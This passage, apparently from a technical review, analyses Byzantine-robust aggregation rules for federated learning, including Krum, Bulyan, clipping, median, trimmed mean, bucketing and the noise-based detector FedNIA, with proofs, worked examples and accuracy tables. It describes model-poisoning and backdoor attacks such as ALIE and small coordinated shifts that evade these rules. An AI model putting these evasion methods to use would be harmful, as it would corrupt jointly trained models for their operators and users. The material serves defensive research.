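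Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if the honest updates are independent and very accurate estimates of the true gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, their formula requires the true gradient to be almost 20 times as long as the typical error of an honest estimate. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails unless clients compute their estimates from more and more examples.

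### Bulyan and the clipping rules

Distance-based rules have a further weakness in large models. If two honest updates differ by 0.1 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 100. An attacker could copy one of them, change a single parameter by 100, and be no further from the original than the other honest update is. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that an attacker can exploit this kind of leeway in high dimensions even against rules with a proof of convergence.

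Their remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum to select a set of updates, then averages the selected values closest to the median for each parameter. This averaging removes large changes to a single parameter that the selection may let through. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan reduces the attackers' leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. However, it needs $n \ge 4f + 3$, so it tolerates malicious clients only if they make up less than a quarter of the round, or at most 11 in a round of 50. If 20 percent of a large population is malicious, about 29 percent of such rounds will contain more than 11 attackers.

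A server that sees individual updates can enforce a norm limit without cryptographic proofs, by shortening any update that is too long. With a limit $M$, this norm clipping turns client $k$'s change $\Delta_k$ into

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ to that length. It must be applied to the change in the parameters, not to the trained parameters themselves. If honest updates are no longer than $M$, the $f$ attackers can move the average by at most $2Mf/n$ compared with honest clients in their place. With $M = 1.5$, the two attackers' updates are clipped from −10 to −1.5 and the average is 0.29, much worse than the median's 0.9. The operator also has to choose $M$. FLAME, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses the median length of the round's updates.

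Centered clipping measures length from a reference point $v$, usually the result of the previous round, instead of from zero:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\, \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Each client can therefore shift the result by at most $\tau/n$ in one step. If $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, attackers who send −10 move the result to 0.86. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced the rule and combined it with worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds. This makes honest updates less noisy, so a small, persistent push is easier to counter. In the paper's tests, centered clipping reached good accuracy with $\tau$ anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000, even without momentum. Momentum needs clients that take part often, so it suits a group of hospitals better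 than a large number of phones.

The table applies each rule to the worked example and lists the rule's limits. The "Server work" entries show how the server's computation grows with $n$ and $d$, mostly as listed by Zhang and colleagues.

| Rule | Result if attackers send −10 | Result if attackers send 0.79 | Condition on attackers | Most attackers in a round of 50 | Server work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
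| Plain average | −2.14 | 0.94 | none tolerated | 0 | $dn$ |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | $2f < n$ | 24 | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean (two per end) | 0.9 | 0.9 | $f \le \beta n < n/2$ | 24 | $dn \log n$ |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 0.9 | 0.9 | under half the weight | 24, if weights are equal | $dn$ per pass |
| Krum | 0.9 to 1.1 (tie) | 0.8 | $2f + 2 < n$ | 23 | $dn^2$ |
| Multi-Krum ($m = 3$) | 1.0 | 0.79 | $2f + 2 < n$ | 23 | $dn^2$ |
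| Bulyan | needs 11 clients | needs 11 clients | $4f + 3 \le n$ | 11 | $dn^2$ |
| Centered clipping (one step) | 0.86 | 0.94 | $2f < n$ | 24 | $dn$ |
| Norm clipping ($M = 1.5$) | 0.29 | 0.94 | influence grows with $f$ | no sharp limit | $dn$ |

### Why no rule survives half

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted values that can move its result arbitrarily far. A single corrupted value can do this to the average. The breakdown point is the trimming fraction for the trimmed mean and one half for the median.

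No rule that uses only the updates can tolerate half or more of the clients being malicious. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with an example. Suppose half of the clients report −1 and the other half report 1. If the first half is honest, the right answer is −1, and if the second half is honest, it is 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no calculation can give the right answer in both. A server could break the tie with outside information such as FLTrust's root dataset, but the operator here doesn't have that.

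Protection weakens well before that point. With four attackers against the five honest clients of the example, the median falls to 0.8, the lowest honest value. With five, the attackers control one of the middle two values, and the result has no limit. Pillutla and colleagues cite a similar bound for the geometric median. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the result is no further from the honest average than

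$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance from that average to the furthest honest update. This factor is 2.7 at $\theta = 0.2$, 6 at 0.4 and 51 at 0.49. A defence that tolerates "up to half" may thus give very little protection at 45 percent.

### What Yin and colleagues proved

Yin and colleagues worked out where training ends up, which a cap on one round's error does not show, for a simplified form of federated learning. All $n$ clients take part in every round, and each honest client holds $s$ examples drawn independently from the same distribution. Instead of training locally, each honest client sends the gradient of its loss on all its data. The server takes one step using the median or trimmed mean of the gradients it receives. Fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but these know the data and the algorithm, can work together and may send anything.

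The strongest result concerns losses that are smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl. With high probability, the model $w_T$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\lVert w_T - w^* \rVert \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L + \lambda}\right)^T \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting model and $w^*$ is the best possible one, with the lowest expected loss on the shared distribution. The bowl curves upward at a rate of at least $\lambda$ and at most $L$. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues, and $\Delta$ determines the error that remains. Apart from constants, logarithms and the dependence on $d$, it has these orders:

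$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \sim \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}} + \frac{1}{s} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed}} \sim \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

The term with $\delta$ or $\beta$ is the error that comes from having attackers, or from allowing for them. Adding clients does not reduce it if the attacker share stays the same, but giving each client more data does. The term $1/\sqrt{sn}$ is ordinary sampling error, which a plain average of honest clients would have too. The median has an extra $1/s$ term because the median and mean of a lopsided distribution differ.

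If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, $\beta = \delta$, and each client has 400 examples, the three terms for the median are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.0025. With 25 examples per client, they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so the extra term becomes the largest. The trimmed mean therefore has the better guarantee when clients have little data.

That better guarantee needs a stronger assumption. For the median, the gradients of single examples must have a variance of at most $V^2$ and a bounded absolute skewness, $\mathbb{E}|X - \mathbb{E}X|^3 / \mathrm{Var}(X)^{3/2}$, in each parameter. For the trimmed mean, they must be sub-exponential, meaning that extreme values become exponentially rare. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on $\delta/\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{d/(sn)}$ by more than a constant factor. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible dependence on the attacker share and the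 amount of data, provided that $\beta$ is close to $\delta$.

The omitted dependence on $d$ is a serious limitation for neural networks. The theorem for the median requires

$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1 + sn\hat{L}D)}{n(1-\delta)}} + \frac{0.4748\,S}{\sqrt{s}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where $S$ is the skewness limit, $D$ is the width of the region of allowed models and $\hat{L}$ is another smoothness constant. Unless the logarithm is below 1, the middle term alone forces clients to outnumber parameters by more than four to one. Even the small digit classifier from the RoFL experiments, with 19,000 parameters, would need more than 76,000 clients in every round. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to $d$.

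Later work confirms that both rules are weakest in high dimensions. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes them as simple and fast, and says they perform well in low dimensions but do not have the best possible dependence on $d$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times that of the best estimators if the only assumption is that the gradients' covariance is bounded.

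The rules can still work where the theorem does not apply. Yin and colleagues trained a linear digit classifier with about 7,850 parameters on only 40 clients, two of which had mirror-image labels. Plain averaging reached 88.0 percent accuracy without the attack and 76.8 percent with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2 percent and the trimmed mean 86.9 percent. This was a mild test because the attackers only poisoned their data and the trimming fraction was set to the exact share of attackers.

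### What the guarantee leaves out

The most important omission is backdoors. The theorem limits how far the trained model can be from $w^*$, the best model for honest data, but not how the trained model responds to inputs that contain a trigger, which honest data do not include. Shifting each of a million parameters by 0.1 moves the model a distance of 100, and the theorem does not rule out a backdoor within that distance.

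Zhang and colleagues point out that most robust rules limit how far the result can be from the honest average but don't guarantee that it has the right direction, and they describe an attack that exploits this. If every honest value in the earlier example is lowered by 0.95, the honest clients send −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.05. Two attackers sending low values bring both the median and the trimmed mean to −0.05. The error is still 0.1, but the parameter now moves the wrong way. This is most likely late in training, when the average change is small compared with the differences between clients.

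The result is also weaker for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Yin and colleagues show only that the true gradient is small at some round, which can happen at a poor model as well as a good one. Their main theorems do not cover FedAvg's many local training steps. They also analysed an extreme version, in which every client trains to completion and the server takes the median once, but their proof covers only quadratic losses. All of these results assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which real clients rarely do.

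### Comparing the rules by their worst case

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure that does not assume identical data. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any updates and any set $H$ of $n - f$ clients that might be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2$$

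where $\bar{x}_H$ is the average of the clients in $H$. The squared error can thus be at most $\kappa$ times the variance among honest clients. In the worked example, that variance is 0.02 and the median's squared error is 0.01, a ratio of 0.5.

The coefficient has to cover the worst case, and no rule can have one below $f/(n-2f)$, which is ⅔ for seven clients and two attackers. Suppose five clients send 0 and two send 1. If the five are honest, their variance is 0, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the attackers may be two of the clients that sent 0. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.16, which is ⅔ of the variance.

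Allouah and colleagues compared four rules and found that only the trimmed mean has a coefficient that shrinks towards zero as the share of attackers does. The coefficients for the median, the geometric median and Krum stay above a positive constant. This makes sense because, with no attackers to allow for, the trimmed mean trims nothing and equals the average, while the other rules still differ from it.

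They also proposed a fix called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, itself included, before the server applies a rule. They proved that this gives the other rules a coefficient of the best possible order. Mixing does not always help. With the median in the worked example, it recovers 1.0 when the attackers send −10, but returns 0.86 when they send 0.79, which is worse than the median alone.

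Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Earlier authors had proved values of $\kappa$ that were sufficient but larger than necessary, so they also defined $\kappa^*$, the smallest coefficient that holds for a given rule. Their version of the score uses one more neighbour than the original Krum, and $m$ can be as large as $n - f$.

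For 100 clients with 10 attackers, their formulas place $\kappa^*$ between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum, and between 0.50 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with $m = 90$. Multi-Krum therefore has a much better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so the result does not prove that its worst case is better. The upper limit for Multi-Krum is loose when attackers are few. With no attackers and $m = n$, the rule is the plain average and $\kappa^*$ is 0, but the formula gives 1.

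In the same setting, Multi-Krum's upper limit drops below Krum's only when $m$, the number of updates it averages, is at least 39 out of 100, and the limit keeps falling up to $m = 90$. The formulas therefore support averaging as many updates as the assumed number of attackers allows. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact value of $\kappa^*$ for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, so there is not yet a full theoretical ranking of these rules for a given number of clients and attackers.

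## Where median and trimmed mean fail

The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean bound the attackers' influence, but the bound grows in proportion to the spread of the honest updates. Honest updates are widely spread when clients hold different data, and in large models, where small differences add up over many parameters.

### Small shifts in many parameters

Attackers who shift each of $d$ parameters by $e$ move the model by $e\sqrt{d}$. In the earlier example with five honest clients and two attackers, the attackers could shift either the median or the trimmed mean by 0.1 using values that no outlier search would find. The same shift in every parameter moves RoFL's 19,000-parameter digit classifier by 13.8 and a network with 11 million parameters by 332.

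In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023), Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena give the largest possible displacement for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction in which they vary most. The robustness coefficient of Allouah and colleagues contains no $d$, but the two results agree. The coefficient compares the squared error with the honest variance summed over all parameters, and that sum itself grows with $d$.

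A large displacement does not identify the attackers, because honest updates are just as far from their average. But honest deviations vary from round to round and mostly cancel, while the attackers always push in the same direction. In the example, the average of the five honest clients has a random error of about 0.06 per round. If these errors are independent, they add up to about 0.6 over 100 rounds, while a steady shift of 0.1 per round adds up to 10.

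Three families of attack exploit this:

- ALIE, short for "A Little Is Enough", keeps the malicious values within the normal variation among honest clients.
- Stat-Opt, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, pushes against the honest average in a fixed direction and is tailored to the rule in use.
- Dyn-Opt adapts the direction and size of the push to the honest updates in every round.

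*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the ALIE attack works even if the attackers cannot see the other clients' data. With 20 percent of clients corrupt, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 percent.

Some filters examine the updates in every direction at once instead of one parameter at a time. They remove updates that lie far out in the direction of greatest variance, and their worst error is about $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, however large the model. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the computation grows as $\delta n d^3$, which is about $10^{19}$ steps for 50 clients, 10 attackers and a million parameters. The filters also require an estimate of how much honest updates vary. Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating this from clean samples, which the server here does not have. Filtering the parameters in small blocks takes less computation,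 but the errors of the blocks then add up just as the errors of single parameters do.

Bulyan is another defense, but it uses little of what clients send. According to *FedGraM* (2025), Bulyan selects $n - 2f$ updates and then averages only $n - 4f$ values for each parameter. With 50 clients ($n$) and 10 attackers ($f$), it averages 10 of the 50 values.

Worker momentum, described earlier, is a less demanding measure. If each client's running average keeps 90 percent of its previous value, the standard deviation of the random noise in an honest client's gradients falls to about 23 percent of its former level, so attackers have less variation to hide in. Momentum does nothing about lasting differences between clients' data.

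Honest clients can also train to make their models harder to disturb. *FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) has each client disturb its own model with deliberately wrong labels, then adjust the parameters so that the disturbed model still predicts correctly. Clients also learn from the global model's predictions, mainly in their middle layers, which are less prone to absorbing errors than the last layer. Combined with defences on the server, this raised accuracy under label poisoning by 17 to 20 percent on four datasets. The method needs no data on the server, but the operator must be able to change the client software.

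### Honest clients with rare data

Suppose seven clients are updating a parameter that helps the model recognise a rare class. Five have no examples of the class and send 0, while the other two have some and send 5. The mean is about 1.43, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that discards two values from each end. Both rules discard the two clients' updates even though no client is malicious. If the same two clients hold the rare class in every round, the parameter will never change.

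In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) compared averaging with the median on MNIST, using 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each successive digit rarer than the one before and gave clients different digits. Averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4 percent, which they say corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were alike, the median reached 97.7 percent. Having each client use more examples per step does not help, because the differences between clients are not random noise.

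Attackers can make the problem worse without sending anything abnormal. In a second experiment, five of 25 clients copied the update of one honest client, which gave that client's data too much weight. No detector could tell the copies from the original by their content. Accuracy fell to 64.3 percent with the median and 37.3 percent with Krum, while plain averaging still reached 92.7 percent. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum does so badly on such data because honest updates form several groups, and Krum may jump between them or choose a malicious update that lies between the groups.

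### A floor under every rule

A server that receives an unusual update cannot know whether it comes from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be the variance of the honest clients' gradients, meaning their average squared distance from the mean gradient. For any training algorithm, there are honest clients and attackers for which the final model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

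$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \Omega(\delta \zeta^2)$$

Here $f$ is the honest clients' average loss, whose gradient is zero at the best model, and $\Omega$ omits a constant factor. With 20 percent attackers, the squared gradient stays on the order of a fifth of the variance among honest clients, however long training runs.

Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean already matches this floor up to a constant. That is weak reassurance, because models trained with it still lost most of their accuracy in the experiments described below.

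Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can avoid the error floor and reach the true optimum if the differences between clients vanish there, as they do when a model is large enough to fit everyone's data. They require the variance of the honest gradients to be at most $B^2$ times the squared length of the average gradient, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule and $\delta$ is the fraction of malicious clients. If $c$ is 1 and 20 percent of clients are malicious, the typical honest gradient can differ from the average by at most 29 percent of the average's length. Clients with a rare class are unlikely to meet this limit.

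The other way is to give up the single shared model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), by Toso, Anderson and colleagues, lets each client keep its own output layer, and shares and robustly aggregates only the layers beneath it. The error bound has no permanent term for differences between clients, and its remaining terms shrink with more rounds or more data per client. This assumes that clients differ only in how they use a common set of features, which is plausible for hospitals that label similar scans differently, but less so if their scanners produce different images.

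### Averaging before applying the rule

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing, which divides the updates at random into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With $s = 2$, the seven clients above form three pairs and one single. In six draws out of seven, the two clients with the rare class are in different groups and the median of the four group values is 1.25. In the remaining draw, they are in the same group and the median is 0. The expected result is 1.07, much closer to the true average of 1.43.

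The table gives test accuracy in percent on clients with different data, with and without groups of two.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | With bucketing | Copied updates | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

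However, bucketing lowers the tolerance for attackers. If the two unusual clients are malicious and send −1,000 instead of 5, the median stays at 0 without bucketing but is usually −250 with it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two can halve the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25. The earlier calculation gave 17 as a safe bound on the number of attackers in a round of 50 clients. With bucketing, 17 attackers would contaminate a majority of the pairs on average, about 14 of 25.

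Nearest neighbour mixing averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead of a random group. The operator must specify the number of attackers $f$, and the server's work grows as $dn^2$. Allouah and colleagues compared the two repairs on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a very uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1). For each combination, the table shows the accuracy in percent under the most damaging of five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0 percent.

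| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same result under bucketing because the 17 clients form only nine groups, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median. The figures overstate the accuracy that a server without a test set could expect, because each is the highest reached at any point in training and such a server could not tell when to stop.

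Mixing did far better here than its proven bound guarantees. Allouah and colleagues proved that it changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$. Wang and colleagues point out that this bound is lower than $\kappa$ only if the attacker share is below $\kappa/(8 + 9\kappa)$. That expression never exceeds one ninth, and the experiment had 24 percent attackers, so the case for mixing at such shares is empirical.

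Mixing also fails to recover a small honest group. With $f = 2$ in the rare-class example, the five zeros stay at 0, the two fives become 2, and the median is still 0. Setting $f$ to 1 gives 0.83, but the defence then no longer allows for two attackers. Because five clients agree, the earlier argument shows that any rule with a finite robustness coefficient for two attackers must return 0 here. Bucketing recovers the rare class only because it lacks this guarantee against two attackers.

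### Newer rules

Wang and colleagues point out that centered clipping lets an attacker pull the result by a fixed amount, however far away the attacker is. In a test with ten honest clients scattered around (0, 0) and nine attackers near (10, 10), clipping drifted away from the honest average even when it started there. Wang and colleagues instead give no weight to updates beyond a cut-off distance, and their rule converged to the honest average in the same test. The rule assumes a limit on how much honest updates differ. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, it beat the competing rules in most cases.

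The same feature works against clients with rare data. In the seven-client example, with a cut-off of 3 and the plain average as the starting point, centered clipping settles at 1.2, while the new rule drops the two unusual clients and ends at 0. Wang and colleagues found that their rule stays robust if the operator assumes that about half of the clients are malicious. But in their formula, that assumption makes the cut-off half as wide as assuming 20 percent would, so it is likely to exclude more honest clients.

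Centered clipping does not avoid the worst case either. When all attackers pull in the same direction, Wang and colleagues' formula gives it a squared error of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ times the honest variance. This coefficient equals $f/(n-2f)$, the lowest any rule can have. The advantage of centered clipping is therefore against updates far from the honest ones, but ALIE and similar attacks send updates close to them.

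*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a clustering method designed to keep honest clients whose updates are outliers. Older methods that always split the updates into two clusters discard honest clients even in rounds without an attack. EnCAgg reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most, and looks for dense clusters. It then generates artificial points at the edge of the honest cluster, which can connect it to honest clients further out. On two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset, EnCAgg outperformed the methods it was compared with, at both low and high proportions of attackers.

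EnCAgg needs no trusted data, but the server must be certain that at least two particular clients are honest. A consortium of banks could perhaps vouch for two members, but the operator of a phone app would struggle to vouch for two users. The method also relies on malicious updates differing from honest ones by more than honest ones differ among themselves, and small coordinated shifts avoid differing that much. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects updates towards a trusted direction, but this requires a root dataset.

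The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* reports that severe differences between clients can still substantially reduce the accuracy of models protected by robust aggregation rules, and can also worsen the performance of centered clipping.

### Backdoors

A backdoor does not need a large change in any one parameter. Honest clients' data contain no triggers, so their updates to a parameter that matters mainly to the trigger may scatter around zero and do little to undo the attackers' changes. Suppose five honest clients send −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Two attackers who push upward can raise both the median and the trimmed mean to 0.01. If honest updates do not counteract this shift, it adds up to 0.5 over 50 rounds. Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with changes small enough to pass robust rules, without reducing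 the models' ordinary accuracy.

Protecting rare data makes backdoors harder to stop. The two clients that sent 5 in the earlier example could be honest clients with a rare class or attackers with a backdoor, and bucketing raises the median to 1.25 in either case. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors that exploit rare data an open problem, and they measured only overall accuracy.

*Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares clients by which parameters matter most and least in their models, instead of by how far apart their updates are. The server multiplies each parameter's value by its change in the round, then ranks the parameters by the size of the result. The top and bottom of the ranking tend to be similar across honest models, even when their data differ, but less similar for poisoned models. The server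 gives less weight to clients whose rankings are unusual.

The method reduced the attack success rate from 51.4 to 21.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 74.6 to 43.2 percent on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes. It needs no data on the server, but a backdoor that still works on a fifth of triggered images is a serious problem in most applications.

### How much accuracy the trimmed mean loses

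Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against untargeted attacks on four image datasets. In each case, 20 percent of clients were malicious, and the attackers knew the aggregation rule and, unless stated otherwise, every honest update. The researchers divided MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each among 100 clients, and for FEMNIST they used 300 real writers as clients.

With FedAvg and the Stat-Opt attack, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 1 percent, although elsewhere the same paper reports a fall from 98 to 96 percent. Accuracy fell more on the other datasets, by up to 50 percent on CIFAR-10.

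FedSGD, in which a client sends a single gradient per round instead of training locally, was less accurate than FedAvg on every dataset, with and without the attack. FedAvg reached 98 percent accuracy on MNIST in 50 rounds. Khan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, where the same attack lowered accuracy from 96 to 81 percent. They argue that fast training gives attackers less time, which is consistent with small shifts accumulating over rounds.

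The Fashion-MNIST experiments divided the images among clients in two ways to vary how much the clients' data differed. One is the Dirichlet split described earlier. The other, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, sorts clients into groups that each favour one class, so each client's data is very similar to that of others in its group.

| Split of Fashion-MNIST | No attack | Stat-Opt | Dyn-Opt |
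|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, bias 0.1 (similar clients) | 89% | 84% | – |
| Groups, bias 0.9 (different clients) | 84% | 75% | – |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | – |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 (more different) | 86% | 59% | 51% |

In the Dirichlet split, making clients more different lowered accuracy by only 2 points without an attack. Under Stat-Opt it lowered accuracy by 21 points, from 80 to 59 percent, and under the stronger Dyn-Opt attack accuracy fell to 51 percent. A test with different clients but no attackers, or with attackers but similar clients, would have missed most of this damage. The split by groups also understates it, because attackers can do less when honest clients have close neighbours.

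MNIST is misleading for much the same reason. The task is easy, so honest updates stay close together, and an attacker who has to stay among them can do little harm. Good accuracy on MNIST may therefore come from the dataset rather than the defence. But in the 17-client experiment of Allouah and colleagues, where the clients' data differed sharply and training ran for 800 single-gradient steps, the worst attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST to 27.5 percent. Khan and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the dataset intrinsically robust. An MNIST result is informative only if the clients' data differ sharply and the attack has enough rounds to work.

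## Testing client models by their activations on noise

Small coordinated shifts get past the median and the trimmed mean because each value looks normal on its own, but they can still show up in the model's behaviour. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and a client raises all 1,000 of the neuron's weights by 0.01. This moves the weights a Euclidean distance of only 0.32, but raises the neuron's output by 10. If the client instead raises half of the weights by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, the distance is the same but the output doesn't change. A limit on the size of updates treats these two changes alike, but running the two models reveals the difference.

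The server has no real inputs on which to run the clients' models. FedNIA, the method of Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, instead feeds each model random noise and examines the activations in every layer.

### How FedNIA scores a client

In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It draws 100 inputs of Gaussian noise, each with the same shape as a real input.
2. It runs the global model and every client's model on all 100 inputs and records the activations in each layer.
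3. It averages each model's activations over the inputs, layer by layer.
4. It trains an autoencoder on the global model's activations.
5. It passes each client's average activations through the autoencoder and uses the reconstruction error as the client's score.
6. It drops the clients whose error exceeds a threshold, set at a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and averages the remaining updates as FedAvg does.

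The autoencoder has a separate sub-network for each layer of the client model. In the first version of the paper, the sub-network's first hidden layer is half as wide as the layer it examines, and its second is half as wide as its first. For a layer of 512 neurons, the encoder therefore has hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons before the code, and the decoder has the same layers in reverse order.

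A plain sum of squared errors would mostly reflect the widest layers, so FedNIA trains the autoencoder with a loss that balances them. In its simplest form, such a loss divides each layer's squared error by the number of activations in the layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\eta_l}\, \lVert a_l - \tilde{a}_l \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\eta_l$ is the number of activations in layer $l$, $a_l$ is the list of those activations and $\tilde{a}_l$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.1 on each of 512 hidden neurons and by 0.3 on each of ten output neurons. The squared errors add up to 5.12 for the hidden layer and 0.9 for the output layer, so the hidden layer would make up 85 percent of a plain sum. Dividing each total by the number of neurons in its layer gives 0.01 and 0.09, so the output layer makes up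 90 percent of the balanced loss. This balancing helps if an attack mainly alters a narrow layer.

Because the autoencoder learns from the global model, the server does not need a trusted client, but the global model must be clean. If a backdoor enters the global model in one round, the next round's autoencoder learns the backdoored activations as normal, and the clients that maintain the backdoor become harder to detect.

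### One average or a hundred responses

Hallaji and colleagues leave it unclear whether the autoencoder trains on a single vector of the global model's average activations or on many vectors, such as one for each noise input. The detector would be quite different in each case.

An autoencoder trained on a single vector can learn to return that vector for any input. If it does, a client's score is the squared distance between its average activations and those of the global model. The server could calculate this without an autoencoder, and the score would mainly measure how much the client's training had changed the model's behaviour. An honest client with unusual data would change it more than most clients.

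The settings suggest that the autoencoder trains on many vectors, since the first version uses 50 passes in batches of ten, and batches make little sense for a single example. But if it learns from 100 individual responses and then scores averages of 100, its training data vary more than the data it scores, because the standard deviation of an average of 100 independent responses is a tenth of that of a single response. The autoencoder may therefore learn to rebuild such a wide range of activations that a poisoned client's average still falls within that range.

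In the revised version, the autoencoder's reconstruction error on new noise inputs differed from its error on the training inputs by 3.25 percent on EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), 3.81 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 5.62 percent on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder has therefore not just memorised particular noise images. However, averages over 100 inputs change little from one draw to the next, so a small gap would be expected if the autoencoder trained on averages. The gap also doesn't measure how well the error separates poisoned models from honest ones.

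An operator implementing FedNIA has to settle this question first. Training the autoencoder on averages from many separate batches of noise would be sensible, because it would then learn from the same kind of data that it scores.

### What FedNIA costs

Scoring 50 clients takes 5,000 forward passes, half as many as classifying CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images once. Training the autoencoder adds computation that grows with the number of passes, the number of activations and the size of the autoencoder. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Hallaji and colleagues found that FedNIA took longer per round than FedAvg, and that the time for both grew in proportion to the number of clients.

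The autoencoder can become very large for image networks. Connecting a layer's $m$ outputs to an autoencoder hidden layer half as wide takes about $m^2/2$ weights. A layer with 512 outputs needs about 131,000, but a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values needs more than 2 billion. The running-time analysis assumes that the autoencoder is smaller than the client model, and ResNet-18, the image network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has only about 11 million parameters. For such a network, the server would have to summarise each channel first, for example by averaging it over the image. This saves memory but loses the information about where in the image a neuron responds.

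### Why noise should work, and what it cannot show

Hallaji and colleagues justify the use of noise with a first-order approximation. Let $\bar{a}(w)$ be the average activations of a model with parameters $w$, and let $\Delta$ be the change that a client's training makes. If the change is small, then

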